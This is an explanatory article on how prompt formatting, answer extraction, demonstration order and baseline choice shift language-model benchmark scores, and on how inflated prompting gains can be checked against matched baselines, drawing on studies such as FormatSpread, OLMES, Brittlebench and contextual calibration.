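# Prompt-format sensitivity and the size of prompting gains in language models

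## How a benchmark score is produced and what a prompting gain is

Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of a language model's accuracy on a test to change with the text around a question, even when the question stays the same. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The prompt is the text that a user or tester supplies. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage that a model gets right. They also publish prompting methods, which are ways of writing the prompt that raise this percentage without changing the model.

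Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in formatting. When a new prompting method raises a score, the gain may therefore come from an incidental formatting change, such as a deleted colon.

### From a question to a score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing models, uses an example from ARC-Easy, a set of real grade-school science questions. The dataset supplies a question about Earth's core, four options and the correct answer, iron. A tester has to turn these into text using a prompt template, which is the fixed text, labels, separators and spacing into which each test question goes. Here are two templates with the question filled in.

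```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Choices:
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

```
QUESTION - Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
CHOICES -
(A) basalt
(B) iron
(C) magma
(D) quartz
ANSWER -
```

A human candidate would answer both versions the same way. Published evaluations vary in these same details. Gu and colleagues found "Question:" and "Q:" within a single paper, and option labels written as "A.", as "(A)" and inside markup tags. The space before a letter also matters because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. OLMES therefore puts a space before each label so that the "B" in the list and the "B" in the answer are the same token.

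The tester may place demonstrations, which are solved examples in the same template, before the test question. Sclar and colleagues write the finished prompt as an instruction, then the demonstrations, then the test question with its answer field empty. A test with no demonstrations is called zero-shot. Published scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, use anywhere from zero to 25 demonstrations. Some testers draw the examples at random. Gu and colleagues use a fixed set of five, chosen by hand, and balance the correct-answer letters to avoid a set in which, say, four of the answers are "A".

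The model now has to yield an answer, and the tester need not let it write anything. In log-likelihood scoring, the harness (the software that builds prompts, runs the model and scores its outputs) appends each option to the prompt and reads off how probable the model finds it. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ of $m$ tokens, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the quantity as

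$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. In the lettered form shown above, the options are single letters. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness scores "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations, so the alternatives never appear together in the model's input.

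In cloze scoring, each extra token lowers an answer's summed log-probability, which favors short answers. Testers can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, because "Whirlpool bath" is rarer text than "Bathtub" regardless of the question. Corrections can also change scores for incidental reasons. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Gu and colleagues saw some models do slightly better with division by characters because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

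The alternative is to let the model write a reply. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed output. Under sampling, it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature sets how widely the draws range. The tester then needs answer extraction (parsing), a rule that turns the reply into something to mark right or wrong. The rule is often a pattern that matches "Answer:" followed by a letter. Under such a rule, a correct reply that ends "so it must be iron" scores zero because it doesn't match the pattern.

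These settings differ even when the test is the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and two of the four prompt templates include an instruction to think step by step.

The last step is to average the results. For MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, the average can be taken over all questions or over the 57 subject scores. Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions correct and put the difference at several percentage points. Gu and colleagues average over subjects and found that the choice seldom matters much.

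All this would be bookkeeping if the choices shifted every model equally. They do not. Biderman and colleagues, who develop one of the most widely used harnesses, ran five models zero-shot on ARC-Challenge, where guessing yields about 25%:

| Model | Cloze form (%) | Lettered form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
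| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in one column and by 46 in the other. Both forms are standard and are called ARC-Challenge, although they are not quite equivalent because only the lettered one shows the answer options.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The five models in the table are base models. Developers train a base model on a very large body of text, only to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The model therefore continues text, and the likeliest continuation of a question may not be the answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, each with an explanation of the error, and they found such passages in a real training corpus. If a base model continues with "C" and then explains why C is wrong, it has imitated a textbook accurately,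 but its answer is scored as incorrect.

An instruction-tuned model has had further training on pairs of requests and good responses. The developers wrap each pair in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the request stops and the response starts. Ordinary text is not expected to contain these markers, and in the tuning data a successful response always follows the last of them, so a question inside a chat template is a request for the right answer. Base models are easier to mis-prompt because the prompt itself has to establish that this is an exam and that the answers are correct, in a form that resembles text from the training data.

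Demonstrations fix much of this problem. According to *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026), base models typically need them to produce option letters at all. Training also helps. Gu and colleagues tracked the base model OLMo-7B-0424 through its training and found that its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. After that, the lettered score overtook the cloze score. For strong models, the cloze form is the worse match. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% in cloze form. Testing every model in the same form will therefore underrate some of them.

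The evaluation setup can affect the choice of training data. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian base models, each trained on a different corpus, under two setups. Both setups used five demonstrations, but they differed in the form of the question, the length correction, the metric and the averaging. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the corpus that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

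Testers mostly score instruction-tuned models on their written replies, so the weak point becomes the format of the output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a reply in the wrong format counts as a wrong answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that works this way, acknowledges that its scores may mix regional knowledge with instruction-following skill, but defends the choice by arguing that a modern model should have that skill anyway.

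This defence is partly right. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is not a significant difference on 198 questions. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt now usually matters little for such models on simple benchmarks. The effects are larger when the model works as an agent with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing the software that operates the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Large formatting effects therefore occur mainly in base models and older tuned ones, the models on which researchers first reported many of the best-known prompting gains.

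### Baselines, gains and the recovered share

Elicitation means getting a fixed model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, sampling or light training. A new prompting method is meant to improve elicitation, and its reported gain is normally the model's score with the method minus its baseline, the same model's score without it.

Whoever proposes a method usually also chooses its baseline or copies one from another source. Copying is risky because the source may have used a different prompt format. Gu and colleagues found two scores for Llama-3 8B on ARC-Challenge, both with 25 demonstrations. A public leaderboard reported 60.2% using the cloze form, and Meta reported 78.6% using lettered choices. If a new method were tested with lettered choices and compared with the leaderboard score, it would appear to gain about 18 points even if it had no effect.

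A matched baseline gets as much prompt tuning, information and computation as the new method, and its answers are parsed as carefully. If the method's inventor tried ten prompt wordings, the baseline also gets ten. If the method's prompt contains worked examples or hints about the task, so does the baseline's. If the method draws many replies per question and takes a vote, the baseline may spend as much computation in some simpler way. The rule for extracting answers has to work equally well on both sets of replies.

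Write $B$ for the reported baseline, $B^*$ for the matched baseline and $M$ for the score of the new method. Then

$$M - B = (B^* - B) + (M - B^*).$$

The first bracket holds the points that ordinary care would have gained without the new idea, and the second holds what the idea adds. The recovered share is the part of the reported gain that disappears when the matched baseline replaces the reported one:

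$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{B^* - B}{M - B}.$$

Suppose a paper reports that a method raises a model's score from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points. Someone reruns the baseline with a sensible template and a working extraction rule and gets 62%. The better baseline recovers 12 of the 15 points, so the recovered share is 12/15, or 80%, and the method adds 3 points. If the rerun had given 65%, the recovered share would be 100%. If it had given 68%, the share would be 120%, and the method would lower the score. A spurious gain is a reported gain that the better baseline recovers entirely or almost entirely.

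The share is a ratio of two differences between noisy scores, so it can take almost any value when the reported gain is small. The remainder is also noisy. On a test of 198 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points from the sample of questions alone ($\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 198} \approx 0.031$), so the 3 points left to the invented method would be weak evidence that it has any effect.

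A harder problem is that the result depends on what counts as equal care. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that ten reasonable templates give the baseline an average of 56% and a best score of 62%. The recovered share is then 40% if the method is compared with the average and 80% if it is compared with the best score. The fair choice depends on whether the method's 65% came from one prompt, written once, or from the best of ten. Papers often leave this out, and Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to report how much prompt engineering they did, and on which models and test sets. OLMES has an explicit rule that every model is run in both the cloze and the lettered form and the better score is kept. This treats all models alike but settles only one of the choices. Sclar and colleagues want researchers to report the baseline's whole range over plausible templates when they compare their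 own system with an unmodified model. No single convention has become standard, and in January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A method that searches for good prompts automatically may bring no improvement over a carefully hand-tuned baseline and still be useful, because it saves the work of tuning by hand. That saving does not show whether the model can do anything a careful tester would have missed.

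### Why the baseline decides claims of sudden improvement

The weights of a fixed model are the same before and after someone finds a better prompt. When the score leaps all the same, it is natural to infer that the ability lay hidden, and then that other abilities may lie hidden too, until somebody hits on the right words. GPT-NeoX-20B shows how little such a leap can take. Biderman and colleagues measured it at 26.5% on ARC-Easy in the lettered form, which is close to guessing, and at 72.4% in the cloze form. A new method that took the model from the lower figure to the higher would have looked like a discovery, with a recovered share of 100%. The ability was real enough, but a standard test would have found it. Before anyone concludes from a reported leap that fixed models can suddenly become much more capable, the baseline has to survive some checks, in this order:

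1. Score the baseline in several templates of the same meaning, and set the spread (the best accuracy minus the worst) beside the claimed gain.
2. Vary the choice and order of the demonstrations, and the order of the answer options.
3. Read the raw replies on both sides, and see whether the extraction rule throws away right answers.
4. Find out how many prompts and how much computation each side had, and compare the winners on questions that played no part in choosing them.
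5. Recompute the gain against a matched baseline, whether it comes from a prompting method, from chain-of-thought prompting (which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer) or from extra training.
6. Ask how much of the leap is left, and whether it still looks sudden.

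## Measuring how far formatting alone moves a score

To compare the spread in scores across formats with a claimed gain, a tester needs a rule for which templates mean the same thing and a way to find the best and worst of them without running every template on every question. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread for this in 2023. The models they tested are several generations old, so their figures are out of date, but later tests still use their definitions.

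### A grammar of equivalent templates

FormatSpread builds templates from fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. A string such as a newline or a comma joins the fields. A list of answer options is a series of fields with numbered descriptors, for which FormatSpread also varies the numbering style (A, B, C or I, II, III) and the punctuation around it ("(A)", "A." or "[A]").

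Two templates count as equivalent when they combine the same fields in the same order with the same descriptors. They may differ in capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering, but not in wording, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Sclar and colleagues filled the grammar with values typical of human-written prompts and excluded unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields themselves share one line. If the numbering changes, the instruction changes to match, so with options I and II it reads "I or II" instead of "A or B".

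This is a strict definition. It leaves out paraphrases, typing errors and the choice of demonstrations, all of which can move a score too. In exchange, it leaves little room to argue that one template asked a different question from another. The two templates below, in which {} marks a slot, differ only in their colons:

```
passage:{}
 answer:{}
```

```
passage {}
 answer {}
```

The task is to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they contain, using four labels. Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons pushed the model consistently towards wrong labels rather than just making its answers erratic.

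### Searching for the best and worst template

Write $m(p_i, D)$ for the model's accuracy on dataset $D$ with template $p_i$. For a sample of $n$ equivalent templates,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

Computing this in full is expensive. With 320 templates and 1,000 questions, the model has to answer 320,000 times for a single task. Most of that work is wasted, because only the two extreme templates enter the formula. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of many slot machines to play next. Its method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each template's unknown accuracy. After $S_i$ right answers in $N_i$ attempts, that distribution is

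$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i).$$

The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw one value of $\theta_i$ at random for every template.
2. Take the template with the highest draw and run it on a small batch of questions that it has not yet met, for example 20.
3. Add the right and wrong answers to that template's counts, and return to step 1 until half the budget is gone.
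4. Spend the other half in the same way on the lowest draws, starting from the counts already collected.

The starting values $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a weak guess that every template performs like the task's original one. Sclar and colleagues set $\beta_i$ to 5 and choose $\alpha_i$ to match the original accuracy, so if the original template scores 60%, $\alpha_i$ is 7.5. If a new template then gets 8 of its first 20 questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(15.5, 17), with a mean of 48%, and it will seldom produce the highest draw again. The search moves on to better templates and returns to this one in the second half, when the goal is to find the worst template.

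With 320 templates and a budget of 51,200 answers, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value. Dividing the same budget equally among the templates gave an estimate that was off by 4 points. Upper confidence bound sampling, another bandit rule, which favors templates with few trials so far, was off by 11.

### What the 2023 tests found

Sclar and colleagues chose 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. They tested Llama-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. Each prompt included one or five demonstrations. Within each task, they kept the choice and order of demonstrations fixed so that only the format varied.

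With just ten random templates per task, the median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama-2 setting. The 76-point maximum came from Llama-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

A spread can only grow as a tester adds templates. Going from ten to twenty would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of templates. The spread also overstates the difference a tester would typically see between two templates. When Sclar and colleagues ran 500 templates per task on Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 4 points on the median task. The difference between two templates picked at random from such a set would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points ($4\sqrt{2}$), smaller than the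 headline gaps but as large as many published gains.

For models that are costly to run, the search covered 320 templates with a budget of 40,000 answers per task:

| Model | Median spread (points) | A quarter of tasks at or above | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, one demonstration | 17.1 | 29.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

The scores in the two rows were computed differently. Llama-2-70B was scored by log-likelihood, but GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so it had to write a reply that began with the right answer. In the open models, scoring written replies this way produced larger spreads, with medians of 12 to 28 points. GPT-3.5's score varied less across formats than Llama-2-70B's, even though its test was probably harsher. The section on answer extraction discusses how much of the sensitivity is an artifact of scoring.

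Formatting also reversed comparisons between models. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one template, the probability that it trailed by at least 2 points under a second template was 0.141. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Such significance tests account for chance in which questions were sampled but not for the choice of template, so two careful testers can publish opposite results that are equally significant.

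### Why a good template does not carry over

The better of two templates for one model is often the worse one for another, so choosing the best template once and using it for every model is unreliable. Sclar and colleagues measured how often the same template in a pair was better for two models, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened in 57% of pairs for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and in 56% for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Even for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%.

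Part of the reason is that the effect of each piece of a template depends on the pieces around it. Across 500 templates per task, the choice of separator clearly divided high scores from low ones on 22% of the tasks, and the choice of capitals did so on none. Capitals still mattered in particular templates. On one task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

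Another experiment changed templates one element at a time, from $p_1$ to $p_2$ to $p_3$. Accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps in 32.4% of multiple-choice cases and 33.6% of the others. Three scores in random order would do so a third of the time. Making small formatting changes to improve a prompt is therefore closer to trying formats at random and keeping the best one than to improving it step by step.

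Results on individual questions show a similar pattern. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models from two families, Sadrieh (2026) found that one template was rarely best or worst on all examples. On average, 54% of the example-level variability came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A template's accuracy is therefore the net result of many small gains and losses, and there is little reason to expect the same balance in a model with different weights.

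None of this fully explains how formatting changes a score, but Sclar and colleagues found some evidence of a mechanism inside Llama-2-7B. They took the model's internal state just before its first output token, compressed it to 100 numbers, and trained a simple classifier to identify which format had produced it. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on every task. Each format leaves a distinct mark on the state the model uses to compute its answer, and how that mark affects the answer presumably depends on training.

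Giving the baseline the same template as the new method therefore does not make the comparison fair (see the section on luckier prompts). Neither does copying a template from a paper about another model.

### The same test on newer models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated this kind of test with a similar grammar, 52 tasks from the same collection and two demonstrations per prompt. They ran eight open models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters on all 52 tasks, but ran GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on only ten because of cost. The table gives results on those ten tasks, with two of the small models for comparison. In the last two rows, each answer is the majority vote across several templates.

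| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5 | 1.8 |

The small models' scores varied four or five times as much as the large models' scores. The large models' spread averaged 3 or 4 points but reached 8 to 10 on some individual tasks, so the average is not a safe guide for a claim that rests on a single task. DeepSeek V3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.1 but was more sensitive to formatting, so higher accuracy did not guarantee greater stability.

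The vote, one of several remedies compared, reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, by at least 44% in nine of them, and left accuracy almost unchanged. It requires one run per template. An older version averages the probabilities from several templates instead of counting votes. On the small models, it lowered the spread significantly in four of eight cases but also lowered accuracy, because a single bad template can pull down an average even when the other templates would outvote it.

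Batch calibration did better on the small models. The tester averages the log-probability that the model assigns to each answer label over a batch of questions, then subtracts this average from the label's score on each question. If a template makes the model favor "yes" everywhere, the subtraction removes the excess. The method raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six, with almost no extra computation. However, it relies on the labels being about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues rebuilt the tasks so that one label was correct 90% of the time, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's, because it corrected a preference that the data justified.

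Light fine-tuning on examples in varied formats produced the highest accuracy of all the remedies, but it significantly reduced the spread on only one of eight models. The accuracy came largely from the training labels. When the training examples came from another dataset, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting.

The way the model gave its answer affected its sensitivity to format as much as most of the remedies did. Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation across formats of about 16 points when it wrote its answer under greedy decoding, and 1.5 points under log-likelihood scoring. All eight small models were less stable when they wrote their answers. This pattern held for short answers, but not for the long worked solutions to math problems that Seleznyov and colleagues report on a poster for the same study. For those, the more sensitive decoding strategy differed from model to model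 and could be twice as sensitive as the other.

### Brittlebench and the wider range of changes

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a broader test in *Brittlebench*, applying 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks, six of which were multiple-choice. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typing errors, deleted short words and stray spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or newlines at each end of the prompt. Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, reword the question. Padding is the closest of the four to the formatting changes in FormatSpread. The typing errors are severe by comparison, since each word has a 0.5 probability of being selected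 for corruption by default.

Romanou and colleagues call a change meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. A model judge found five failures among 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes, and it agreed with human experts 94% of the time. A question that passes this test can still be hard for both people and models to read.

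**Splitting the variance.** Spread compares scores on the whole test, so it can hide changes on individual questions. Romanou and colleagues therefore start from a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version of the prompt. Each cell contains 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Row mean | Variance within row |
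|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The total variance of the sixteen entries splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance of the row means, here 0.137, and reflects differences in how hard the questions are for this model. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance within rows, here 0.109, and reflects answers that flip between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as a share of the total variance, which is $0.109 / 0.246$, or 44%.

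In the example, the original prompt and the version with typing errors both score 50%. Comparing their accuracies would show no effect, although two of the four answers have changed.

The prompt accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These are shares of variance, not of the score. A model with 95% accuracy has a total variance of only 0.0475, so flips on as few as a tenth of the questions could supply half of it. The prompt's share also depends on which changes are tested, because harsher changes produce more flips. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so any randomness in the model's output counts as sensitivity to the prompt, which is why they describe the prompt component as an upper bound.

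The next table shows how many points the most damaging change in each group of changes took off the score, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks with no demonstrations in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
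| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale brings stability. The columns show that the two studies largely agree on formatting in the narrow sense. Damaged words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Padding lowered scores by less than 2 points on average for the two commercial models and by between 5 and 22 for the open models. The averages hide differences between benchmarks, and for GPT-5 the 95% interval on the padding effect runs from 0 to 10.9 points.

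Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and slightly helped Llama 3.1 8B. One possible reason, which Romanou and colleagues raise, is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have put the questions into standard language that other models handle easily. The result is therefore weak evidence about how rewording by people would affect scores.

Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. One of the ten only puts spaces around punctuation marks, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such similar losses from unrelated changes may come from some difference between the original run and the later ones. Repeating the original test would help to settle this, but the study has only one run of each. GPT-5 also ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum, and it scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below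 Qwen3-32B. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the model performs at full effort.

Changes can also raise scores, which is more worrying when judging prompting methods. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the model writes out a solution, the added-context group of changes raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. If someone had introduced a persona or an emotional appeal as a new method and tested it only on this model, the 12-point gain would have looked publishable. The same group of changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 11 points.

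**Rankings.** A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between neighbors, and several of the models are close. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, are less than 2 points apart on the unaltered questions. With no demonstrations, rank correlations, which measure how far the order moved, averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for newlines. Swapping two neighbors among six models gives 0.94, so the padding changes did considerably more than reorder models with nearly equal scores.

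### Models that reason before they answer

Romanou and colleagues found that prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step slightly reduced the points it lost when questions had typing errors, deleted short words or extra spaces. The average loss fell from 2.79 points to 2.38, a statistically significant difference. A larger improvement might have been expected, because a model that restates the problem in its own words depends less on the original layout. The changes to the questions also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, according to a model that graded it.

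The evidence looks better for models trained to reason at length. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models, with reasoning switched on, questions from the US law school admission test. Ku used three prompts: a bare question, a detailed prompt that assigned an expert persona and prescribed a method, and one that asked for only the letter of the answer. The main comparison used 1,037 questions from ten past tests.

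| Model | Bare question (%) | Persona and method (%) | Letter only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

No model showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that every pair of prompts was equivalent to within 2 points. Scores near 98% leave little room for a prompt to help, but the two small models had room to improve and still varied by at most 1.5 points. The prompts differed in their instructions, not in punctuation or spacing, so the result does not directly test the effect that Sclar and colleagues measured. It is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the prompt made no significant difference to gpt-oss on hard science questions.

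Ku also ran the three prompts on a newly released test of 77 questions. The distilled Llama model scored 53.2% with the bare question, 59.7% with the persona and method, and 70.1% when told to give only the letter. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), and a paper with no other data could have reported a 17-point gain from a one-line instruction. On the 1,037 questions, the score with the same instruction was half a point lower than with the bare question.

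## Checking the choice and order of examples and answer options

Sclar and colleagues varied the template but kept the solved examples and their order fixed. A tester also has to choose which examples to use, how to order them and, on a multiple-choice test, how to order the answer options. In models from 2021 to 2023, these choices could change a score by tens of points. The effects are mostly smaller in recent models, but they can still account for a gain of a few points.

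### Four examples make 24 prompts

Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, and each order gives a different prompt with the same information. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders on SST-2, a set of movie-review snippets to label as positive or negative. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

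They then repeated the test with five random sets of demonstrations on several tasks. Because of cost, they tested the largest model on only two sets, in 12 orders each. The table gives mean accuracy over all runs, with standard deviation in brackets, for SST-2 and for Subj, which involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The "selected" columns give the mean after applying a selection method described below.

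| Model | SST-2, all orders (%) | SST-2, selected (%) | Subj, all orders (%) | Subj, selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 63.8 | 52.1 (0.7) | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 78.7 | 54.4 (7.9) | 65.8 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 84.8 | 56.4 (9.1) | 68.6 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 81.8 | 59.7 (10.4) | 70.9 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 80.2 | 49.1 (2.9) | 54.3 |
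| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 93.9 | 71.2 (7.3) | 76.3 |

Increasing model size removed sensitivity to example order on SST-2 only at 175 billion parameters, and did not remove it on Subj. The smallest model appears stable on Subj because it is guessing regardless of the order. Adding more examples to the prompt raised accuracy, but much of the variation between orders remained.

An order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5B model and 51.6% on the 0.8B model. The orders' scores on the two GPT-3 models had almost no rank correlation (0.05).

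Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, by pushing nearly all predictions onto one label. Lu and colleagues used this to pick good orders without any right answers:

1. Give the model each of the 24 prompts and let it continue the text, so that it writes further examples in the same format.
2. Pool these examples and discard the labels the model wrote, which may be wrong.
3. Under each order, have the model label the whole pool, and compute the share $p_v$ of examples that receive each label $v$.
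4. Keep the four orders with the highest entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$.

An order of examples that labels 95% of the pool positive has an entropy of 0.20, and one that splits it 55 to 45 has 0.69, so the method keeps the second. A variant averages the entropy of each example's label probabilities, which penalizes orders that make the model very confident about every example. Across eleven tasks, the first version improved scores by a relative 13% and the variant by a relative 9.6%. Both work best when the true labels are about equally common.

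On SST-2, the selected orders raised GPT-2 1.5B's score by 15 points over the average order, so a lucky order alone can produce a gain of that size.

### Three biases and a correction

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested the 2.7B GPT-3 model on SST-2 with four demonstrations and found that accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order. With two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the order was reversed. They traced the instability to three biases.

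The first bias is toward the majority label. If most of the demonstrations are positive, the model predicts "positive" too often. With a single demonstration, it often repeats that example's label, which explains why a one-shot baseline can be weaker than a zero-shot one. On DBPedia, which asks for the type of thing an encyclopedia entry describes, the 2.7B model fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

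Recency bias makes the order of demonstrations matter because it favors labels near the end of the prompt. It can outweigh the majority label. In one prompt, three of the four demonstrations were positive, yet nearly 90% of the predictions were negative.

The third bias is toward words common in the training text. DBPedia's 14 classes have equal numbers of entries, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering the demonstrations cannot fix this bias, but renaming the labels might.

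All three biases tend to shift the label probabilities in a constant direction, so a tester can estimate the shift and remove it. The procedure, contextual calibration, replaces the test question with a content-free input such as "N/A" and reads off the label probabilities $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. For a real question with label probabilities $\hat{p}$, the corrected scores are

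$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0.$$

The softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the rule is equivalent to dividing each label's probability by its content-free probability and choosing the label with the largest result.

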